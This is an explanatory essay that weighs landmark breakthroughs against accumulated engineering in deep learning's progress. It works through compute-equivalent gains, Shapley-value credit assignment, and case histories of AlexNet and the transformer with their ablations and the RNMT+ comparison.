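# How much of deep learning's progress came from landmark breakthroughs, and how much from accumulated engineering

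## The question, the ingredients and how a gain is measured

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, stacks of simple numerical layers, on large numbers of examples. It became the dominant approach to image recognition in the years after 2012 and to language processing after 2017, and nearly every prominent AI system now uses it. Popular histories attribute this progress to two events. In 2012 AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. A rival account attributes most of the progress to gradual improvements: more and cheaper computing, cleaner data, better-tuned training and many small refinements.

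The choice between these accounts matters to people who forecast AI. Those who think progress depends on breakthroughs have to guess when the next one will come, and may expect slow years before it, while those who credit steady refinement can extend a trend line. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the second approach. GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much training computation as GPT-2, an OpenAI model about four years older. The paper assumes that training methods also became three times as efficient each year, which multiplies the growth by about 80 over four years and brings the total increase in "effective" computation close to a million-fold. If most of that 80-fold gain came from one or two discoveries, it may not be repeated over the next four years.

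Such assumptions have changed forecasts a lot. Ajeya Cotra's model of when human-level AI might arrive originally had a median of around 2050, as Anson Ho recalls in a 2026 essay for the research institute Epoch AI. The writer Scott Alexander later argued that this may have been more than a decade too late, because Cotra had underestimated how fast algorithms and data would improve. Forecasts can also err in the other direction. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many forecasts assume efficiency improves smoothly whatever the amount of computation. Their experiments suggest that progress has been less even.

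### What goes into a trained network

A language model takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It computes these probabilities using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The model's architecture is the set of layers it has and how they connect. Before the transformer, the dominant architecture for language was the LSTM, a recurrent network that works through a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer relates the tokens of a passage to one another directly and can process them in parallel during training.

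Training sets the network's weights. The network repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text, and after each batch of predictions the optimizer, a rule for updating weights, adjusts them to reduce the error. The training recipe includes the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage, and regularization, which discourages the network from merely memorizing its examples. The data is another ingredient, meaning which text is used, how much of it there is and how carefully it was filtered.

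The remaining ingredient is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses the common approximation C = 6ND, which counts six operations per weight per token for a model with N weights trained on D tokens. A model with 100 million weights that trains on 2 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25, roughly 17 million times as much. The formula also implies that, for a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model must train on fewer tokens.

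Researchers track training by the loss. For a language model, this is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p were always 1/10, the loss would be about 2.3; at 1/5 it would be about 1.6. Pretraining loss is this average on text held out of training, measured before any later stage of training begins. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9 for their data. Loss is a poor measure when the training data change, because a model does better on text that resembles what it learned from. Patel and Han varied the data, so they instead scored their models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

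To find out whether a new idea helps, researchers compare it with a baseline, the existing method. If they haven't tuned the baseline well, the new idea looks better than it is. For example, SGD, the simplest optimizer, long had a reputation for training transformers poorly compared with the newer Adam. But Srećković and colleagues, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found only a very small gap once SGD had the right settings. In an ablation, the researcher instead starts with a complete system, removes or reverts one component, and measures how much performance suffers.

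### Who credits what

The landmark view comes naturally to the institutions that produced the landmarks. Google DeepMind tells its own history as a series of breakthroughs, among them the transformer, which its predecessor Google Brain "invented" in 2017. Its head, Demis Hassabis, said that about 90% of the breakthroughs underpinning the modern AI industry came from Google Brain, Google Research or DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. Hassabis is an interested party, and his figure only makes sense if breakthroughs can be counted. He does not credit landmarks alone, though. In an interview in CMSWire, he described the company as pursuing both new architectures and the scaling of current ideas, and added that scaling "also involves innovation".

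The standard text on scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He finds the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers put their own understanding of the problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and an opposing approach that scales up search or learning eventually overtakes theirs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people play. Sutton attributes this pattern to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which is easy to ignore because it changes little during a single research project.

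In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argues against relying on hand-built knowledge, a narrower claim than the one people often cite the essay for, that compute deserves all the credit. Search and learning are methods, which somebody had to invent, and Sutton counts convolution, a layer that applies the same small filter all over an image, among the ideas that survived in vision. On this reading, the transformer can be both a landmark idea and a confirmation of the bitter lesson, because it is a general method that makes good use of more computation. The essay contains no measurements, so it can't be used to work out how much of any advance came from the method and how much from the machines.

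A third camp credits data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge objects to forecasters' usual practice of subtracting the growth in compute and calling the remainder "algorithmic progress". That term normally covers any fall over time in the compute needed for a given performance, so it includes gains from better text as well as from better designs. Millidge thinks better text accounts for a large part of the remainder, and wants to count data separately from compute and algorithms. Millidge acknowledges that this view rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. Patel and Han have since tested it experimentally.

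Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is a prominent advocate of the case for many small refinements. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) describes a steady supply of "compute multipliers", changes that cut the cost of reaching a given result. Most are about 1.2x, some are about 2x, and occasionally one reaches 10x. He guesses that they total around 4x a year, which would take about eight 1.2x changes or two 2x changes.

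Amodei applied the same trend line to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to leading American ones at a much lower reported training cost. He reasoned that at 4x a year, a model as good as the previous year's best should cost a quarter as much. He judged DeepSeek's model to be worse than that by a factor of 2, so a cost eight times lower would have been ordinary. He called it "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". A reader who didn't know the trend could have taken the same model for a breakthrough. In the essay, Amodei argues for export controls on chips and does not list the multipliers behind the 4x, so the figure is only an insider's estimate.

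Steven Byrnes doubts that there were so many refinements to find. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes describes two schools of thought. One holds that there are a great many possible improvements, which together yield orders of magnitude in efficiency over thousands of person-years of work. The other, which Byrnes favors, holds that people quickly get close to the best their data and hardware allow, and after that only a change of paradigm helps much. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency by less than 10x since 2018. That is about 30% a year, far below Amodei's 4x.

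Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models, while Amodei has a great deal. But part of the gap comes from their definitions. Amodei includes better ways of running a model on the hardware, whereas Byrnes counts those separately, along with data and the techniques that let models handle long texts.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers need a common unit to compare a new optimizer with a new architecture or a cleaner dataset. The usual one is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. If the old method needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5 and the new one needs 2 × 10^20, the gain is 5x.

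Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it from the other end:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the change, and record its performance.
2. Record the performance of a model that uses the same C with the change.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the improved performance.
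4. Divide C′ by C.

If the gain is the same at every scale, both ways of measuring it give the same number. But some gains grow with compute, and for those the four-step version gives a larger figure because it gives the old method a bigger budget in the comparison. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a test at one scale is enough only for gains that stay constant.

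It may seem roundabout to express an improvement in compute when the loss is right there. The reason lies in the shape of scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss to compute, model size or data. For a modern transformer at small scale, Gundlach and colleagues fitted

L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

where L is the loss and C the compute in FLOP. With an exponent that small, doubling the compute removes only about 6% of the loss above the floor, and ten times the compute removes about 19%. Differences in loss that look trivial can therefore be worth a great deal of money. The same arithmetic makes small refinements hard to establish. A 1.2x gain, the commonest kind on Amodei's list, lowers the loss above the floor by less than 2%. Anyone who wants to claim one has to know the noise floor, the spread in results among identical runs that differ only in their random seed.

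The size of a gain also depends on the test used to measure it. InstructGPT is an OpenAI method that trains a finished language model further on human examples and preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold would have. On some other language tests the equivalent increase was more than 130-fold, and on many there was no gain. No single number therefore describes the gain from InstructGPT, and the same caution applies to any headline figure for progress as a whole.

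### Why credit depends on the order

Even with perfect measurements, dividing the credit is hard because changes can interact. Suppose change A alone gives a 2x gain and change B alone gives 3x. If their effects were independent, the two together would give 6x, but if they reinforce each other, they might give 12x.

| | Worth of A | Worth of B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A added first, then B | 2x | 6x | 12x |
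| B added first, then A | 4x | 3x | 12x |
| Shapley value (log scale) | 2.8x | 4.2x | 12x |

If change A alone improves the old system 2x, change B alone improves it 3x, and both together improve it 12x, then A gives a 2x gain to someone who starts from the old system and a 4x gain to someone who already has B. Both figures are correct, but researchers get the wrong total when they measure each change's gain separately and multiply the results. Adding each change separately to the old system gives 2 × 3 = 6x, half the true total. An ablation study, which removes each change separately from the finished system, gives 4 × 6 = 24x, twice the true total.

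Real components behave in much this way. Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the gains from their separate ablations gave a far larger figure than the improvement they measured with all the changes together. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because nothing else in it suits that engine, so anyone who judged by the result would overestimate how much engines had improved.

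One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, from game theory, which gives each change its average contribution over every possible order of adding them. Since gains multiply, it makes sense to average their logarithms, which amounts to taking a geometric mean. A gets √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8x and B gets √(3 × 6) ≈ 4.2x, and the two shares multiply back to 12x. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide the credit for better image recognition among algorithms, compute and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) does the same for language, dividing the credit between compute and algorithms. Both papers use nonlinear statistical models, whose coefficients don't give the shares directly.

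The method also involves arbitrary choices, including the scale. On an ordinary scale, where the old system counts as 1 and the finished one as 12, A contributes an average of 5 of the 11 points gained and B contributes 6, or 45% and 55%. On the log scale, the split is 42% and 58%. The method also gives every order equal weight, though history followed only one and some others make no sense. For instance, rotary position encodings mark word order inside a transformer's attention layers, so nobody could have added them to an LSTM that had no such layers. The number of systems to test also doubles with every change, so ten changes require 1,024 combinations.

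### Novelty, efficiency and usable scale

People who disagree about whether something was a breakthrough are often asking different questions. They may want to know whether the idea was new, how much compute it saved, or whether it let researchers train models at a size where the older methods failed. The same idea can count as a breakthrough by one of these measures and not by another.

In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed with a model named Chinchilla that developers had been building their models too large and training them on too little text. Correcting this required no new kind of layer or optimizer, yet Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it produced a gain of about 3.7x at 2023 budgets, more than most named inventions. By contrast, a measure based on FLOP misses the gain from FlashAttention, which reorganizes a transformer's arithmetic so that chips lose less time moving data. This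 saves time and energy but doesn't change the number of operations.

Patel and Han argue that most of the value of research on model design lies in making larger scale usable. As models, texts and clusters of chips grow, the signals that steer the weight updates explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes impractically slow. Much of the work on architectures and training recipes has gone into overcoming these limits. Experiments on small models tend to undervalue this work because small models seldom run into the limits. In the extreme case, the old method levels off and no amount of compute would bring it to the new one's performance, so the compute-equivalent gain does not exist.

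Byrnes gives an example of how usable scale and efficiency get mixed up. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then find a way to get back to 60%, and could fairly claim a 1.5x improvement. But an outside observer would see more compute and unchanged efficiency, so a forecaster who multiplies the growth in compute by the engineers' 1.5x counts the same gain twice. Byrnes would count it all as compute. An explanation of what made the larger training run possible would also have to credit the engineers.

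## Case histories of AlexNet and the transformer

AlexNet and the transformer are the main examples used to support the view that deep learning advanced through landmark breakthroughs. Both papers' reference lists show where the components came from, and both papers report tests of what happens when some of those components change.

### AlexNet's ingredients

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million photographs, which online workers labeled by hand using 22,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017 its organizers ran an annual contest on a subset with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

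The 2012 winners were Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who entered under the name SuperVision. They describe their network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It has 60 million weights in eight layers. The first five are convolutional, and in the last three every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The main ingredients all existed before the contest:

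| Ingredient | What it does | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | Apply the same small filters all over an image | Fukushima, 1980; LeCun and colleagues had trained such layers by backpropagation by 1990 |
| Data augmentation | Adds shifted, mirrored or recolored copies of the training images | Simard and colleagues, 2003 |
| GPU training | Runs the arithmetic on graphics cards | Oh and Jung, 2004; Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006, for convolutional networks |
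| The ImageNet dataset | Supplies labeled photographs by the million | Deng and colleagues, 2009 |
| ReLU | Makes a unit output its input if positive and zero otherwise | Nair and Hinton, 2010 |
| Dropout | Switches off a random half of the units at each training step, to discourage memorizing | Hinton and colleagues, 2012 |

Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating how each weight affects the error. Dropout was only months old, and Krizhevsky and Sutskever had helped to develop it. The contest paper itself added a way to split one network across two graphics cards and local response normalization, in which strongly active units damp their neighbors. It also used overlapping patches in the pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping the largest value in each small patch.

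The team trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 video-game cards. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so each held half the network and the halves exchanged data only at certain layers. Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times and took five to six days. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, estimates that this took about 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP in total and that an ordinary processor of the time would have needed well over a month.

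When a journal reprinted the paper in 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues added a prologue and an epilogue that give much of the credit to data and hardware. They write that deep networks had disappointed people in the 1980s because the networks needed far more labeled examples and computation than anyone had. They call the ImageNet dataset "the essential missing ingredient". In the original paper, they had already predicted that their results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

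But every team in the contest had the same 1.2 million images, and teams had been training other methods on ImageNet since 2010, so data alone can't explain why one entry did so much better than the rest in 2012. More likely, the large labeled dataset helped a large neural network more than it helped any other method in the contest, and the network would probably have been of little use on the older datasets of tens of thousands of images.

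### Earlier networks on graphics cards

A group at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, had most of this working more than a year earlier. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained deep convolutional networks on GTX 480 and GTX 580 graphics cards, 10 to 60 times faster than on a CPU. For their largest networks, one pass through the data took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. They also augmented their data. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, shifting the training images by up to 5% cut the error from about 29% to 20%.

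The same group won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with an error of 0.56%, compared with 1.19% for people, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the group. The best entry without a neural network made six times as many errors as the group's. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, February 2012) reported records on half a dozen benchmarks. One was a set of Chinese characters with 3,755 categories and about 939,000 training images, nearly as many as in the ImageNet contest. But the images were much simpler. Each showed a single character in 48 × 48 gray pixels, while AlexNet took in 65 times as many numbers per photograph.

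Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) describes AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, as a variant of his Swiss group's networks. He has a stake in the matter, but Krizhevsky and his Toronto colleagues also called their two-GPU design "somewhat similar" to the Swiss one. The Swiss networks used tanh, an older type of unit, instead of ReLU, and didn't use dropout. These differences may have mattered even on small images. On CIFAR-10, the Swiss group's eight networks had an average error of 17.4% individually and 11.2% when combined. Krizhevsky and colleagues report 11% for a single four-layer network, but their paper doesn't describe it, so we can't tell from this comparison why it did better.

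### The margin, and why there are two figures for it

ImageNet's official results list two entries from SuperVision, the AlexNet team. One used only the supplied training images and had a top-5 error of 16.4%. The other also used images from the full ImageNet collection and had an error of 15.3%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. The abstract of the AlexNet paper gives 15.3% without mentioning the extra images, which is probably why that figure is common. The organizers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists the team at 16.4% and puts the other figure in a note. The 16.4% figure is fairer for comparing methods, since the Tokyo team reported no extra data.

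Both figures come from combining several models. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five lowered it to 16.4%, and adding two networks first trained on all 15 million images lowered it to 15.3%. So 8.0 points of the 10.9-point margin came from the basic network, 1.8 from averaging, and 1.1 from the two extra networks and their data. The Tokyo team computed hand-designed descriptions of edges, texture and color for patches of each image, condensed them into long lists of numbers called Fisher vectors, trained a simple classifier for each kind of description, and combined the scores. A separate ImageNet analysis found that SuperVision did better on nearly all of the 1,000 categories, so its lead did not depend on a few easy ones.

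### What the ablations measured

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of several choices separately. The table gives the changes in percentage points. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the program's first guess was wrong.

| Change | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Local response normalization | −1.4 | −1.2 |
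| Overlapping pooling | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Random color changes during training | over −1 | not given |
| Averaging predictions over ten crops of each test image | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Averaging five networks | not given | −1.8 |
| Removing a middle convolutional layer | about +2 | not given |

The two-card result probably understates the value of a bigger network, because the one-card version kept a full-size final convolutional layer and so had more than half as many weights as the two-card version.

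Some of the best-known ingredients have no entry. The team measured ReLU's effect on speed, and found that a small network on CIFAR-10 reached a 25% training error six times faster with ReLU than with tanh. For dropout, the team reported only that the network overfitted substantially without it, memorizing its examples, and that dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. The team gave no figure for random cropping of the training images either, but wrote that without it they would have had to use much smaller networks.

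The measured effects are small compared with AlexNet's margin. The top-5 gains from the extra filters, normalization, pooling and test crops sum to 4.0 points, half of a single AlexNet's lead over the Tokyo entry, though gains measured in separate ablations may not add up. The rest of the lead must come largely from things nobody ablated, namely learning the features from pixels in a deep network and the combination of ReLU, dropout, cropping and fast GPU code that made such a large network trainable. Because these ingredients made a larger scale usable, measuring how much error they remove at a fixed size would miss most of their value.

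Two of the paper's own novelties soon disappeared. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford tested local response normalization in their 2014 network VGG, found no benefit, and left it out of the deeper versions. Splitting the network by hand across two GPUs became unnecessary as memory grew and software improved. According to lecture notes from Imperial College London, PyTorch, a standard programming library, now handles such splitting automatically. ResNet, Microsoft's winning network of 2015, also dropped dropout and had one fully connected layer where AlexNet had three. It kept the convolutions, ReLU, augmentation and GPU training, all of which predate AlexNet. In the 2012 ablations, normalization had appeared to reduce top-5 error as much as doubling the filters did, so a component that helps one system may not help the next.

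### Was AlexNet a discontinuity?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, tried to measure how far AlexNet departed from the trend in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. The group estimated how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, and looked for jumps of more than ten years. AlexNet's jump fell short of that, at three, four or six years depending on the scale.

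The best entry had an error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Another improvement of 2.4 points would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error was 16.4%, which is 7 points lower, or about three years' progress at that rate. The same calculation gives about four years using the logarithm of the error, and about six using its reciprocal. AI Impacts considers these two scales more plausible, because reducing the error from 50% to 49% should be easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%.

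All three answers rest on a line through two points. A line fits any two points perfectly, so they can't show whether progress was linear or how much it normally varied. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". A small change in the data could also change the result. If the 2011 winner had scored 26.8% instead of 25.8%, the jump on the reciprocal scale would have been nearly twelve years, and AlexNet would have counted as a discontinuity.

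A difference of one percentage point could easily arise for reasons unrelated to progress. The Xerox team that won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8% entered again in 2012 with the French institute INRIA. On ImageNet's results page, the team estimated that its new training strategy was about 2% better than the previous year's, but its error rate rose to 27.1%. Either the 2012 test was harder or something else in the entry had become worse, and in both cases the difference between two years' winners is an unreliable measure of a year's progress.

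According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, so the trend also reflects only hand-designed features. AlexNet did much better than expected from that trend, but without earlier ImageNet results for convolutional networks, we can't judge whether it was a surprising step for them.

The table combines the organizers' figures up to 2013 with later figures from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

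| Year | Best top-5 error | Reduction from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% (AlexNet) | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% (ResNet) | 47% |

AlexNet's year did not bring the largest proportional improvement. The field began improving faster and kept up that pace for several years, while later networks matched AlexNet's accuracy with less and less compute. A test for a single jump above the old trend line would miss this change in slope. On this evidence, AlexNet looks more like the start of a faster trend than an isolated leap.

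Some of that speed came from people changing what they worked on. The contest drew 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014, compared with 21 in the three years before 2013 combined. The vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* quotes Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as saying that mainstream vision researchers had "largely forsaken" these networks until 2012. AlexNet led them to return, which is a large effect for one paper and one that no ablation can measure.

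### Where the transformer came from

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. Translation systems of the time had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which used those vectors to write the translation one token at a time. Many of the best systems used LSTMs for both. Attention connected the two by letting the decoder use the most relevant parts of the source sentence as it wrote each token.

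Self-attention applies the same idea within one text. From each token's vector, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query by every token's key to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the average of the values under those weights. For all tokens at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, softmax turns scores into weights, and d is the number of entries in each key. The scores are divided by √d because they tend to grow with d. Large scores can make the softmax put nearly all the weight on one token, which leaves almost no signal for training.

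As with AlexNet, most of the parts were already in use:

| Component | What it does | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Read one sequence and write another | Sutskever and colleagues, 2014; Cho and colleagues, 2014 |
| Attention between them | Lets the decoder consult the source sentence | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 |
| Adam | An optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight | Kingma and Ba, 2014 |
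| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep stacks easier to train | He and colleagues, 2015 |
| Label smoothing | Trains the model to be slightly less than certain | Szegedy and colleagues, 2015 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps the values inside a layer in a stable range | Ba and colleagues, 2016 |
| Self-attention | Relates the tokens of one text to each other | Cheng and colleagues, 2016; Parikh and colleagues, 2016 |

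The paper's own inventions were the √d factor and multi-head attention, which runs several smaller attention operations side by side so that each can pick out a different kind of relation. Its boldest step was to rely entirely on self-attention, without recurrence or convolution. Vaswani and colleagues knew of no earlier model of this type that had done so.

"Attention Is All You Need" replaced recurrence with self-attention largely for speed, since an LSTM must process tokens one at a time and extra chips can't shorten that work. Self-attention also does less arithmetic on short texts. The arithmetic in a self-attention layer grows as n²d and that in a recurrent layer as nd², where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of each token's vector. With 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic. Other researchers were already using convolutions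 for the same purpose in ByteNet (2016) and ConvS2S (2017), but in those models the number of operations needed to connect two words rises with the distance between them.

### The original results

Translation researchers score their systems in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On a standard English–German test, the larger transformer scored 28.4, against 26.4 for the best earlier ensemble of models. For English–French, the abstract gives 41.8 and the main text 41.0. The best earlier ensemble scored 41.3, so only the abstract's figure beats it. The larger model trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics cards, and a smaller one for 12 hours.

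Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training the small transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. It scored 27.3 on English–German translation, better than a ConvS2S ensemble that took 23 times as much compute. Part of that gap comes from ensembling, which uses a lot of compute to gain a last point or so. The best single rival scored 26.0 with about six times the small transformer's compute. On the English–French data, which had eight times as many sentence pairs, the small transformer scored 38.1, below all four single models in the comparison.

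These FLOP figures are rough estimates, which the team made by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU. If a model left its GPUs idle half the time, the estimate would be double the arithmetic actually done. The scores for the older models came from other groups' papers, with whatever training recipes those groups had used.

The paper's table of variations starts from the small model and uses a different set of German test sentences:

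| Variation | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Small model, unchanged | 25.8 |
| One attention head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| 32 attention heads | 25.4 |
| Keys a quarter as long | 25.1 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
| Feed-forward layers twice as wide | 26.2 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 |
| Learned instead of fixed position codes | 25.7 |
| Large model, trained for three times as many steps | 26.4 |

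Removing dropout, then five years old, lowered the translation score by 1.2 points. Using a single attention head, which removed one of the paper's main inventions, lowered it by 0.9. Label smoothing made the model worse at predicting the reference translation's tokens but better at translating, so whether it helped depends on the measure. The table includes no estimate of noise, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 may mean nothing.

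The biggest omission from the table in "Attention Is All You Need" is a row that replaces self-attention with an LSTM and keeps everything else, which would test the title's claim. No row removes residual connections, layer normalization or Adam either. The table only compares ways to set up a transformer, so it can't show how much of the gain over older systems came from attention and how much from the accompanying training recipe.

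### The recurrent model that caught up

Within a year, a Google team that included two of the transformer's inventors took up that problem. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) observed that each new translation architecture came with a "bag of tricks" that might work just as well in older ones. They used the newer techniques to rebuild GNMT, Google's LSTM translation system from 2016, as RNMT+, which was still recurrent.

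RNMT+ changed both GNMT's training recipe and its architecture. The new recipe added label smoothing, more dropout, and a learning rate that rises at the start of training before it falls. It also made training synchronous, so all the GPUs finish a batch before the weights change, whereas GNMT's GPUs updated the weights independently. The new architecture added layer normalization inside the LSTM cells, more encoder layers that read in both directions, and multi-head attention between encoder and decoder. The researchers then compared RNMT+ with a transformer and ConvS2S using the same software and data, but took GNMT's scores from its published results.

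| Model | English–French BLEU | English–German BLEU | Operations per sentence pair (billions) | Graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 38.95 | 24.67 | not given | not given |
| ConvS2S | 39.49 | 25.01 | 15.7 | 32 |
| Transformer, small | 39.43 | 27.26 | 6.2 | 16 |
| Transformer, large | 40.73 | 27.94 | 31.2 | 16 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 | 28.1 | 32 |

The recurrent model finished slightly ahead in both languages. Chen and colleagues report a small standard deviation for each score, but it measures fluctuation near the end of one training run, not how much scores vary between runs, so it is safer to call the result a tie. Even a tie means that a model could gain about 2 points over GNMT in French and nearly 4 in German without giving up recurrence.

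Better training explains only part of the transformer's gain. The transformer introduced multi-head attention, and removing it from RNMT+ lowered that model's score by 0.6 points. Removing label smoothing lowered it by 0.7, and removing synchronous training by 1.3. Neither model trained stably without layer normalization, so its contribution could not be measured. The large transformer also broke down without synchronous training, while RNMT+ only got worse. The transformer therefore depended more on its training recipe than RNMT+ did, at least with the other settings held fixed.

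The transformer's architecture was also changing. In the 2017 paper, normalization comes after each layer's main computation, but Chen and colleagues used a version that puts it before, a detail they considered very important to performance.

RNMT+ needed about 10% fewer operations per sentence pair than the large transformer, so the transformer had no advantage in FLOP at this size. But each card processed 50 examples a second with the transformer and 30 with RNMT+, and Chen and colleagues made up the difference by using twice as many cards for RNMT+. The transformer's main benefit here was fuller use of the hardware. FLOP counts leave out this benefit, which matters more as training runs grow.

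The team also built hybrids. A transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.1 in French, and the reverse combination scored 39.9, which suggests that the transformer was better at encoding a sentence and the LSTM at generating one. Most large language models since then have nevertheless consisted of a transformer decoder alone, so the decoder's results in the 2018 translation tests do not explain the transformer's lasting advantage.

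The tie did not slow the transformer's spread. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review that also notes RNMT+'s better scores, reports that virtually all the systems in a major 2018 news-translation contest used the transformer. With nearly all entrants using the same architecture, speed and data decided who won. Facebook's team, which came first in English–German, used lower-precision arithmetic to train its model nearly five times as fast on one eight-GPU machine. It later improved its results with hundreds of millions of machine-generated sentence pairs.

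### What would have happened otherwise

The AlexNet and transformer papers each combined many known parts with a few new ones, and AlexNet's new parts were among the first that later networks dropped. Case histories like these are good evidence of what was new in a paper, but much weaker evidence of how long progress would have taken without it.

AlexNet's history supports opposite answers. By early 2012 the Swiss group had the graphics cards, the code, the data augmentation and a string of contest wins, and ImageNet was open to anyone. Another team could plausibly have won with a large convolutional network a year or two later. Yet nobody entered one in 2010 or 2011, although convolutional networks had been running on graphics cards since 2006. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that, around the time of their win, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and others because it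 used neural networks. Given that attitude, it might have taken longer for another team to combine the existing methods.

ByteNet and ConvS2S show that others were also trying to avoid step-by-step processing, so an equally parallel design might well have appeared soon even if the transformer had not. RNMT+ comes closest to showing what could have been achieved without the transformer, because it is an experiment and not just a chronology. But its builders knew about the transformer and borrowed from it. The two models also tied at about 380 million weights, which doesn't establish whether LSTMs would have kept up at much larger sizes.

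These histories also cover only papers that succeeded. Many other papers from those years must have combined known parts in new ways and led nowhere, but hardly anyone writes their histories. The two famous cases therefore can't show how often a promising combination becomes a landmark.

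## Experiments that retune older methods

RNMT+, a recurrent network trained with the newer recipe, matched the transformer. Researchers have run the same kind of experiment in many parts of deep learning, giving an older method the same tuning effort, training recipe and compute as its successor and then comparing the two again. If the gap shrinks, part of the apparent advance came from differences in how the methods were trained and tuned.

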